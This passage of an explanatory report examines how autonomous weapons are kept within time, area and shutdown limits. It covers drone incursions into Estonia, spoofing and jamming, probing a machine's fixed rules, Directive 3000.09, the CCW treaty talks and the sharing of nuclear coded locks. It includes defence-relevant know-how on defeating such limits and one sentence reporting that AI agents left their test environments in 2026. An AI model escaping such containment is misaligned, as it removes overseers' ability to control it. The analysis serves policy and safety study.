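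By late November Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace, on 12 days. Six came down in the country, one of them on a power station's chimney. The defence minister, Martin Herem, compared this with the thousands of drones that had attacked targets in Russia near Estonia. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2 per cent strayed into Estonia. But 39 is a minimum, because Estonian radar picks up objects below 100 metres only intermittently. In August people found wreckage from a drone whose arrival nobody had recorded. These figures come from Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

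The cause remains in dispute. Ukraine's foreign ministry claims to have intelligence that Russia diverts the drones on purpose. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, attributes the incursions to jamming and false signals, which Russia relies on heavily because it has too few conventional air defences for attacks on this scale. If so, the strays could be a side effect. Herem says mistakes in setting routes are also possible, and has no confirmed explanation for a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia. According to PBS, some European officials have wondered whether the drones were acting autonomously.

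Part of the argument is about margins. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew close to the border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies it. Suppose a drone flies parallel to a border at 150 kilometres an hour, and interference turns it 10 degrees towards the line. From 20 kilometres away it takes 46 minutes to cross. From five kilometres away it takes less than twelve, which leaves much less time for the drone to recover a good position. (These numbers are invented.)

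Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, suggested fitting drones with switches that would destroy them if they went off course, UNITED24 Media reported. An onboard switch can't respond if false signals make the drone appear to be on course, and jamming may cut the link that a remote switch needs. Switches could also destroy drones by mistake. If that happened to 2 per cent of 3,000 drones, Ukraine would lose about 60 of them to prevent at most 39 incursions.

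Russian drones stray as well. Romania recorded more than 40 incursions in the first half of 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*. Western officials suspect that some were deliberate provocations, which are easy to deny because the limits on drones can also fail by accident.

### Interfering with position and contact

Jamming blocks a navigation signal with noise, while false signals imitate a real one and are harder to detect. When false signals succeed, every limit that depends on position can fail at once, including the geofence and the route to the disposal area. Navigation satellites also supply the time, so a munition's time limit should run on the munition's own clock.

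Gradual deception is the hardest kind to detect. A machine can compare its satellite position with one calculated from its own motion, but the calculated position drifts, so a slow disagreement between the two may look normal.

Iran may have used false signals to capture a drone in 2011. That December it displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance aircraft. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which switched it to autopilot, and then sent false satellite signals that made a landing site in Iran register as its home base in Afghanistan. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned.

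The condition of the aircraft somewhat supports Iran's account, because a drone that is out of control usually hits the ground hard. However, American military navigation signals are encrypted and difficult to imitate, so Iran's account works only if the drone was using an unprotected signal, perhaps because jamming had blocked the protected one. Iran had an obvious reason to boast and the United States to blame a fault, and the public evidence does not show which account is correct. Either way, the drone's fallback neither brought it home nor destroyed it.

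A similar dispute arose in September 2026, when Iran claimed to have captured a Saildrone, an American uncrewed boat. A US official denied the claim (Barrett, 2026, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*).

### Triggering the fallback on purpose

An enemy who can make a machine register an exit gains some control over what it does next.

| Fallback | What an enemy gains by triggering it |
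|---|---|
| Hold fire | Time to get past |
| Return to base | An unwatched stretch of coast |
| Stop and wait | A machine to board, or an obstacle in a harbour entrance |
| Self-destruct | The loss of a weapon without firing a shot |

If every boat in a fleet goes home when its link drops, an enemy with one powerful jammer may clear the whole coast without damaging a boat. This is an argument for mild fallbacks wherever they are safe enough. For example, a boat that locks its gun and keeps reporting helps an enemy much less than one that leaves.

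An enemy has to know what the fallback is before using it in this way. One way to find out is to provoke the machine and watch how it reacts. States have long tested each other's crews like this, but crews differ from one another and may realise they are being tested. A machine running fixed rules reacts the same way each time, and so does every other machine with the same software.

Suppose the patrol boat turns away whenever another vessel comes within a fixed distance, and an observer knows only that the distance is below 1,600 metres. Each approach can halve the range of possible distances, so five approaches can narrow it to 50 metres (1,600 / 2⁵ = 50). No single approach need look hostile, but the boat's logs are worth reviewing because someone might notice five near-identical encounters in a week.

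### What the defences cost

Independent navigation lets the machine find its position without satellites. Terrain matching works well over hills but not over the open Gulf of Finland, where there is no terrain to match, and good motion sensors are expensive. A force with 25 million dollars could buy 1,000 drones at 25,000 dollars each, but only 833 if better navigation added 5,000 dollars to the price. If half of the cheaper drones reached their targets, 60 per cent of the better ones would have to get through to hit as many. That may well happen under heavy jamming. But this calculation leaves out the value of preventing incursions, because that benefit goes to the neighbours.

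Authenticated commands protect against forged orders, such as a fake recall. The sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the machine repeats the calculation to check it. With a 64-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The message also needs a time or a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine recall and send it again. Authentication doesn't help against jamming, which stops genuine messages from arriving.

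Authenticating commands mostly burdens the people who manage the keys. They have to get the right keys to every unit and replace them whenever an enemy captures a machine. If a commander's key is missing or out of date, the machine rejects orders from its own side, including a recall. The Patriot battery that never received its identification codes shows how easily key distribution fails at the start of a war.

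Keeping limits secret makes them harder to probe, but it also hides them from people who need to stay out of the way. The Tornado inquiry noted that the return procedures for aircraft had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. If they had, the Tornado might have taken another route. Secrecy also ends when an enemy recovers a machine with its software intact.

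Varying the limits avoids some of this, because an observer who learns how the boat reacted yesterday can't be sure how it will react today. But a safety limit can only be made stricter. If the patrol boat must turn away at 300 metres to avoid a collision, it can turn earlier but never later. If it picks a distance at random between 300 and 700 metres for each encounter, it turns 200 metres sooner than necessary on average. Testers also have to show that the boat is safe at every distance in that range, and the boat is harder for its own side to predict.

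### Failures and successes that stay hidden

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often limits fail. A machine that reaches an exit and comes home as planned gives reporters nothing to write about, and many of the failures are secret. The Air Force announced the loss of the Reaper promptly but gave few details, and more came out a year later through leaked documents. Reuters learned of the drone-boat collision from people who passed it videos. (Auto GCAS is an exception among the successes, perhaps because a rescued pilot makes a good story.)

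Public cases also tend to be those in which the machine left military land or crossed a border. A drone that breaks its limits over a battlefield may be counted as an ordinary combat loss. Investigators can also have little to examine. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) concerns a drone that lost contact during an operation in May 2009 and was never found. Software leaves no wreckage, and the public learned from company disclosures that AI agents had left their test environments in 2026.

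Evidence about attacks is worse, because a force that can reliably divert enemy drones will want to keep its method secret, and the victim will want to hide the weakness. The claims that do appear may therefore come disproportionately from states that want to look capable. One good investigation can still establish how a limit failed, but these cases can't show whether the Shadow's flight was a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million event.

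### Loosening limits in war

Jamming gives commanders the most direct reason to loosen a limit. Anduril says that early in the war in Ukraine, electronic interference cut the effective hit rate of many drones to between 10 and 15 per cent. Suppose a force launches 100 munitions that are not allowed to attack without a link, and jamming cuts 70 of the links, so only 30 can attack. The commander can let all 100 try by dropping the rule, but the enemy will then have defeated a safety limit without tampering with the software.

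The commander may see no harm from the change for a long time. Suppose it raises the chance of a serious accident from one in 1,000 missions to one in 200. A unit's chance of flying 50 missions without such an accident falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent, so most units would conclude from their own experience that the old rule had been too cautious. But across a hundred such units, the expected number of accidents rises from 5 to 25.

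There is a respectable case for accepting some of these failures. Soldiers die while waiting for equipment, and use in the field exposes faults that no trial would have found. Anduril has cited the view that "an 85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands today beats a perfect one that arrives too late. But whether 85 per cent is enough depends on what fails the rest of the time. A munition that misses its target 15 times in 100 is often still worth having, whereas a fallback that fails that often sends weapons into places where nobody has agreed to accept the danger.

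Armed forces react to accidents differently in peace and in war. The Navy restricted its Fire Scouts within weeks of the flight towards Washington. After the boat collision off California, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying autonomy software. In Iraq, the Patriots stayed in action after shooting down the Tornado because Iraqi missiles were still a threat, and they shot down the Navy F/A-18 within two weeks.

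Ukraine faced a similar choice in 2026. Estonian officials had told Kyiv by May that they expected it to control its drones better, but drones kept crossing the border until late November. The ports they targeted handle nearly 40 per cent of Russia's oil and gas exports. Grounding the drones until engineers solved the navigation problem would have given Russia months of relief, but continuing to fly them put much of the risk on people in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, who had no say in the drones' limits.

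## What do military rules and international talks require?

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The United States has published fairly detailed rules for its own forces, but it can change or waive them. In November 2026 the states that have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 gave themselves two more years to draft an international text, but did not decide whether it will be binding.

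### The American directive

The main limit in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon must "terminate the engagement" or request operator input if it can't finish within the intended time and area. Trials must show that it will do so, but the directive sets no numerical limits on the time or area. A forty-minute window and a two-day window can both comply if the commander intended them and the trials support them.

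This rule covers only attacks, so it would not apply if the patrol boat drifted into a neighbour's waters with its gun locked. The directive also does not specify what a munition should do after breaking off an attack, so designers and planners have to choose between circling, returning and self-destruction.

Two other provisions cover shutdown. Trained operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. Neither provision mentions a permanent communications link, so a munition that loses contact can probably comply by ending its own attack when its time limit expires.

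The directive lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure, which makes the developer responsible for foreseeing them. But it requires only an acceptable level of risk, not the lowest possible level, which a force could reach "by never engaging targets".

Most autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check the limits on time and area and the risks to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, they also check that somebody will watch for changes in the surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. In the terms used earlier, such changes may shrink D or make P grow beyond it.

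The six munitions over the headland would need this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, but these munitions do not qualify as semi-autonomous because they attack any transmitter of one radar type. Under the directive, a type of target is not a "specific target group" that an operator has selected.

The directive has large exceptions. Operator-supervised weapons can skip the senior review if they target objects and defend either uncrewed vehicles or crewed bases and ships under sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed machines, so it does not cover the reconnaissance drone that flew from Arizona to Colorado or an AI agent that defends a computer network.

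### The revision of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text therefore appears to be the latest public version.

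The memorandum calls for AI that is controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for robustness, which it defines as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a sensible aim for a navigation system, but it is hard to combine with a fallback that ends an attack whenever the weapon leaves its operating domain. A new directive would have to specify which functions should continue outside that domain and which should stop.

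The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects troops from a supplier that withdraws its software during a war. It also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can warn the military but can't switch the system off.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the department would offset any cut in testing or in commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies on military AI, was calmer, telling Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change".

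Congress may also write some of these rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10. It would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Weapons would need human supervision, a way for people to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. A munition designed to work without a link might not meet those conditions, depending on how strictly the Pentagon interpreted them. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would reach final passage.

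### Voluntary declarations

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree that military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and safeguards against failure, such as "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no limits on time, place or targets.

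If a system is shut down only when it behaves in unintended ways, the shutdown comes late. The patrol boat with the false position was still following the trawler as its designers intended, so an operator looking for odd behaviour might have noticed nothing until the boat crossed a border. A rule requiring a response to every detected exit from the operating domain would lead to earlier action, but also to the false alarms described earlier.

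NATO's 2021 principles use almost the same wording as the American directive on disengagement and deactivation. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Neither is more specific than the directive.

Support for such declarations has weakened. Their main forum is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that China endorsed the joint declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but abstained the next year in Seoul, where more than 60 countries signed, including the United States. At the third summit, in Spain in early 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused.

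The Spanish document, *Pathways to Action*, drew on a report by a commission of experts. The commission wanted military AI to comply with international law and people to remain responsible for it from design to use. It also wanted to bar AI from authorising nuclear strikes. A country that refuses to sign may still have limits of its own, as the United States did with its directive. But other states can't plan much around a promise that a government can drop within two years.

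### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has asked for binding rules since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people. For all others, it proposes limits on the type of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict the situations in which they are used, for example to those where no civilians are present, and require human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation".

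The written domain for the headland satisfies much of this, because it limits target type, time, area and number of attacks. But the evidence that civilians are absent stops being valid before the attack window ends, and the domain does not require a communications link. If jamming cuts the munitions off, nobody can supervise them or intervene. Their clocks will still end the attack at 02:50, which limits the harm but is not human supervision. The brigade would therefore have to shorten the window and find a dependable link, or use another weapon. Under the American directive, it could launch the same munitions without a link if they had passed the senior review.

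### China's definition

China proposed a much narrower ban in a working paper for the treaty talks in 2022. It listed five traits of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human controls it at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself, and its abilities grow beyond what people expect.

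On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five traits. A working shutdown therefore exempts a weapon from the new ban, even if it has the other four. Existing law would still forbid indiscriminate attacks with such a weapon, but the ban would add no further restriction on it. The ban would probably affect few real projects, because hardly any commander wants a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and can't be stopped.

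The definition also leaves open how well the shutdown has to work. If an operator can stop a munition by radio on a test range, but jamming blocks the command in most battles, the manufacturer could still argue that there is a way to terminate the weapon. A timer that ends the flight raises a similar problem because it terminates the weapon, but nobody can use it to stop an attack early.

The same paper counts a weapon as acceptable only if humans can suspend it at any time. A Harpy-type munition fails this test when it loses its link, but it doesn't fit the paper's definition of an unacceptable weapon either, because it attacks only certain targets and does not learn. Much of what armed forces build falls into this gap between the two categories. Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous, and the gap would let China support a ban while keeping nearly every weapon it might want.

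### The treaty talks

The talks take place under the CCW, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. According to Just Security, the United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026.

In 2023 the CCW's expert group agreed a report that came close to the ICRC's list. Under the report, states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target a system can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The report left each state to judge when these limits were necessary. Draft articles that the United States and several allies proposed in the same year also listed mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation. By 2025 the chair's working draft was built around "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase broad enough for states with very different weapons to accept. The group adopted its final report in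 September 2026, after American and Russian changes. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that these changes had heavily watered it down.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the conference. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the count includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

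The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia also blocked the agenda on the first day.

Løvold, who wanted a treaty, describes how the draft changed during the talks. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though few delegates seemed to know what that was. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate"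 had become "elaborate" and that mention had been removed.

The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The result commits states to produce a text rather than just hold more discussions, but the United States or Russia can still block the text in 2028 or agree to it only as a voluntary framework.

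### The texts compared

| Text | Limits it names | Shutdown | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Time, area and other constraints, as the commander intends | End the attack or ask an operator; procedures to deactivate | US forces only, with exemptions and waivers |
| US Senate committee bill (2026) | Keeps the directive's review | A way to intervene or terminate; fail-safe mechanisms | US forces, if it becomes law |
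| Political Declaration (2023) | Well-defined uses | A safeguard, with deactivation as an example | No |
| Red Cross position (2021) | Target type, duration, area, scale, situation of use | Timely intervention and deactivation | No; a proposal for binding rules |
| Chinese working paper (2022) | None | People can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | No; a proposal |
| CCW expert group report (2023) | Target type, duration, area, scale, "when necessary" | Not among its listed limits | No |
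| CCW mandate (2026) | Left to the drafters | Left to the drafters | Undecided |

These texts agree more than the disputes in Geneva suggest. The American directive, the ICRC's position and the expert group's report all include limits on time and area, and most of the texts provide for some way to stop a weapon. None of them sets a maximum duration, a maximum area or an acceptable failure rate for the shutdown, whereas the treaty rules on mines set deadlines and failure rates. The texts also don't describe a safe state for the weapon to reach after it stops attacking.

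### Should the limits be binding?

Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war assume a person judges each attack and were not designed for machines that choose targets. The laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. They don't specify how old a reconnaissance report may be when a munition relies on it. A treaty could set a maximum age, or at least require planners to set one and record their reasons.

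Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned just before the conference that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology. In the meantime, national policy offers only partial protection. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the American directive an inadequate response, and the events of 2026 support part of that criticism, because a president could order a rewrite in 90 days. A state can also withdraw from a treaty, but it usually has to give notice, which gives other states time to prepare.

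Opponents reply that existing law already forbids the worst weapons. A commander who releases a munition that cannot tell a radar from a school breaks the law whether or not software chose the target. Rules written now could also be wrong in a few years. A fixed limit of thirty minutes might rule out a munition that could search safely for two hours, and so push a commander towards artillery that does more damage. Military planners add that a state obeying a limit puts itself at a disadvantage against one that does not.

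Horowitz has warned that negotiations could become disconnected from what armed forces are doing. The REAIM figures support that warning to some extent. States that want binding rules could write a treaty outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out, at least at first.

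The claim that existing law is enough seems right about principles but weak on detail. The law explains why an indiscriminate weapon is illegal, but it doesn't help the brigade on the headland choose between an eighteen-minute window and a forty-minute one. The argument about changing technology is good against fixed numbers in a treaty, but much weaker against a duty to set limits for each mission, because the numbers could then change with the weapon. Such a duty would require little change from the United States, since its own directive already comes close to it. In Geneva, the United States and Russia objected mainly to binding force and prohibitions, so their objections would not necessarily prevent agreement on limits in a voluntary text.

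### How could anyone check?

Opponents make a stronger argument when they say compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two munitions that look identical may have different limits, and a software update can change those limits overnight. Outsiders also can't tell from a strike whether a person approved the target.

Even domestic checks are hard for outsiders to see. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to give information about specific weapons under review. The Senate bill would help by requiring a central repository of failures and near misses, and records of how weapons select targets. It would also rely on the Pentagon's operational test office. Liang reports that this year's request cut that office's proposed budget by two-thirds.

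A state could demonstrate its shutdown to foreign observers, but a short demonstration proves little. Thirty successful shutdowns in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 shutdowns without a failure. The trials would also need realistic jamming, which a state may not want to show to a rival. The American mines performed worse in Kuwait than in tests, which is a reason to distrust trials in easy conditions.

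Limits on place, time and number of attacks are easier to check after an incident, because wreckage and radar tracks show where and when a weapon struck. Investigators also need to know what limits the weapon carried. Before a mission, a state could give a neutral body a cryptographic hash of the file that contains the operating domain. A hash is a short string calculated from the whole file, and changing one digit of the file changes the string. The hash reveals nothing useful about a sufficiently varied file, especially if the state adds a secret random number before computing it. If a munition later hit a village, the state could hand over the file and the random number, and investigators could confirm that nobody had altered the file since launch.

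This would expose a commander who rewrote the limits afterwards, but it would not prove that the munition had loaded that file. A state with something to hide could also refuse to produce the file. Treaty drafters could make refusal count against the state, but the CCW has no inspectors to investigate further.

Physical limits are the easiest to inspect. If a munition's battery lasts forty minutes, no change to its software will keep it in the air for two days, and an inspector can measure the battery without reading any code. Limiting the battery also shortens the munition's range and leaves less reserve for reaching a disposal area against the wind.

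## What happened when states shared nuclear weapon safeguards?

A state that knows how to keep its own weapons within limits can also help a rival do the same, without waiting for a treaty. The closest precedent comes from nuclear weapons. Between 1961 and 2007, the United States passed the idea of a coded lock to the Soviet Union and shared more complex safeguards with Russia, but it withheld its locks from China and Pakistan. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared the four decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using archives and 20 interviews. Ding argues that a state can share a simple safeguard by passing on the idea, but can share a complex one only if scientists on both sides have already learned to work together.

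### From coded switches to built-in locks

A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until somebody enters a code. It is meant to stop people who can reach the weapon but have no authority to use it. Other devices stop a bomb from exploding in a fire or a plane crash.

By around 1960, the United States had spread nuclear weapons across allied bases in Europe. On one runway, visiting inspectors found a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with live nuclear weapons, guarded by a single 18-year-old American with a rifle. The American said he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft tried to leave without permission. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead. Records published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that American officials feared both an ally seizing a weapon and a deranged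 individual firing one.

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stop a deranged individual;
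- meet the legal and political requirements for American control;
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle;
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner expected the available equipment to deter unauthorised use by troops and probably to protect decisively against individuals. Protection against seizure needed more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

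The 1962 equipment was simple. In bombs and longer-range missiles, an electromechanical switch kept the weapon inoperable until the switch received the right number. Bombs that engineers couldn't easily modify got a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner estimated that the widest programme would cost about $23 million and be complete by August 1964.

A four-digit code has only 10,000 combinations, so someone trying one every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours to find it. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), later locks took codes of six and eventually twelve digits, and locked up after a limited number of wrong attempts. Trying every twelve-digit code at the same rate would take more than 300,000 years, even without the limit on attempts.

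A thief with tools and time wouldn't need to guess the code, because the early locks sat in circuits that a competent electrician could reach and wire around. Designers therefore moved the lock deep inside the weapon and surrounded the vital parts with a skin that reacts to tampering. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, a New York Times investigation by Sanger and Broad (2007), reports that in some designs, disabling the lock sets off a small explosion that ruins the warhead.

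Locks became much harder to share once they were built into the weapon. A coded switch can be explained in a paragraph, and an engineer who has never seen an American bomb can build one. A built-in lock, however, has to suit a particular warhead, including its wiring, its explosives and the kinds of damage that would disable it without setting it off. Helping another country with such a lock means discussing the internal design of its bombs, and probably of one's own.

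Even an excellent lock depends on how people handle the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the code for American long-range missiles was eight zeros, though the Air Force denies it.

### The Soviet Union, 1961–63

In December 1962, seven weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a speech at a conference in Michigan. American scientists also explained the idea to Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. They didn't have to supply hardware or blueprints, because Soviet engineers could design a switch that requires a code. Since the speech was public, Moscow could also take the advice without admitting that it needed help.

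Accounts of this episode often get the date and the content wrong. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, wrote that the United States had shared "the technology" in the 1970s, but Ding documents the sharing of an idea about a decade earlier. The error may come from a separate American approach in 1971, in which the Soviet side reportedly showed no interest.

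It is much less clear whether the speech led to any Soviet locks. Early Soviet safeguards were procedural. Units compared the codes in a launch order with codes the General Staff had given them in advance, and the warheads for early missiles probably stayed in storage. Devices that physically blocked a weapon came "much later", according to *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025). The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that by September 1991 all Soviet long-range weapons had electronic locks that needed codes from the leadership. Soviet designers may have remembered the American advice or reached the same solution independently. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can share a simple safeguard with an enemy, but it does little to show that the enemy will adopt it.

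Such locks stop people who lack the code, but they might not have stopped the plotters of the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, who included the defence minister. Blair told the newspaper that three senior commanders had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much depended on individual officers.

### China, 1990–99

China asked the United States directly for help. American scientists made nine visits to China during the 1990s, and their hosts repeatedly raised the subject of locks, but the United States provided none. Sanger and Broad report that experts in the Clinton administration feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and give China insights into how American systems worked.

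*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how American and Chinese scientists came to work together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security after the political opening of the early 1970s. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, calls China "a latecomer in all and eager to learn". But working together on reactors doesn't necessarily make people willing to discuss warheads. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon secrets, which made any further help politically very difficult.

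### Pakistan, 1998–2003

The United States debated helping Pakistan safeguard its nuclear weapons after the country's first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then the danger was easy to imagine, because two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*.

The Bush administration approved a secret programme worth almost $100 million. It paid for training, helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences and equipment to detect nuclear material, but did not include advanced locks. The total runs to 2007, beyond the end of Ding's case, and is slightly less than 1 per cent of known American aid to Pakistan over the period.

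The State Department and other agencies concluded that sharing the locks with Pakistan would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Some officials worried that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks. Pakistan suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable Pakistani bombs.

Pakistan's suspicion would have been hard to dispel. A good built-in lock is designed to resist inspection, because anyone who can open it and trace its circuits may also learn to bypass it. Pakistan could not have checked a sealed American lock for a kill switch without breaking the seal, and an unsealed one would have revealed American methods. Pakistan could have avoided the problem by building its own lock with American advice, but that would have required frank conversations about Pakistani warheads. Pakistan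 would not even tell the Americans where it kept its weapons, and often refused to show them how it used the equipment they had supplied. One former official told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

Published descriptions of the programme are fragmentary and occasionally sensational, according to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*. The Columbia Journalism Review (2007) recalled a 2004 NBC report that American money had helped Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes". This is hard to reconcile with the Times account, although codes can authenticate an order without locking a warhead. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, treated the Times article as definitive confirmation that the United States had not shared the locks. Pakistani officials have said that they developed their own code locks.

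### Russia, 1994–2007

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left thousands of warheads with armed forces that could barely pay their soldiers. The US Congress had just passed a law to fund securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. According to *Cooperative Threat Reduction*, a history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, some in Russia welcomed the aid as a way to meet their arms-reduction obligations during a deep economic crisis.

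By this time American and Soviet weapons scientists already knew each other. In 1988 they had measured underground explosions at each other's test sites to see whether they could verify a treaty on testing. Directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and joint research followed. In December 1994 the two countries formally agreed to exchange information about warhead safety and security.

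Under the agreement, specialists exchanged methods for protecting warheads against accidents and unauthorised use. Sanger and Broad report that both governments declassified some warhead information to speed this up. Russia already had electronic locks, so the exchange was valuable because specialists could discuss how complex protection works and fails, which no speech could have conveyed.

### Ding's explanation

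Ding starts by distinguishing knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, which passes between people who work together and cannot be fully written down. A drawing can show where a lock sits in a warhead, but not everything an engineer has learned about which seals leak after fifteen years or which test results look fine but shouldn't be trusted.

Written information is enough to share a simple device, so the giver reveals little and the two sides hardly need to meet. Sharing a complex device requires long conversations between weapons scientists, in which the giver may reveal its own designs and the recipient may expose a weakness or accept a component with a hidden flaw. Each side therefore needs some confidence in the other's motives before these talks begin. According to Ding, that confidence comes mainly from earlier technical cooperation, during which scientists get to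 know their counterparts and learn how much they can safely share.

| Case | Safeguard at issue | Earlier contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple coded lock | Occasional meetings | Idea shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Advanced locks | Visits from 1990; earlier contact mostly civil | No locks shared |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advanced locks | Very little | Basic equipment and training only |
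| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex warhead safeguards | Joint measurements in 1988, laboratory visits in 1992 | Methods shared |

Unlike rivalry alone, the theory explains why the Soviet Union, the most dangerous enemy the United States had, got help within weeks of a crisis that nearly ended in nuclear war, while Pakistan, officially an ally, did not get the locks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that a lack of earlier engagement impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

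### Costs, benefits and the law

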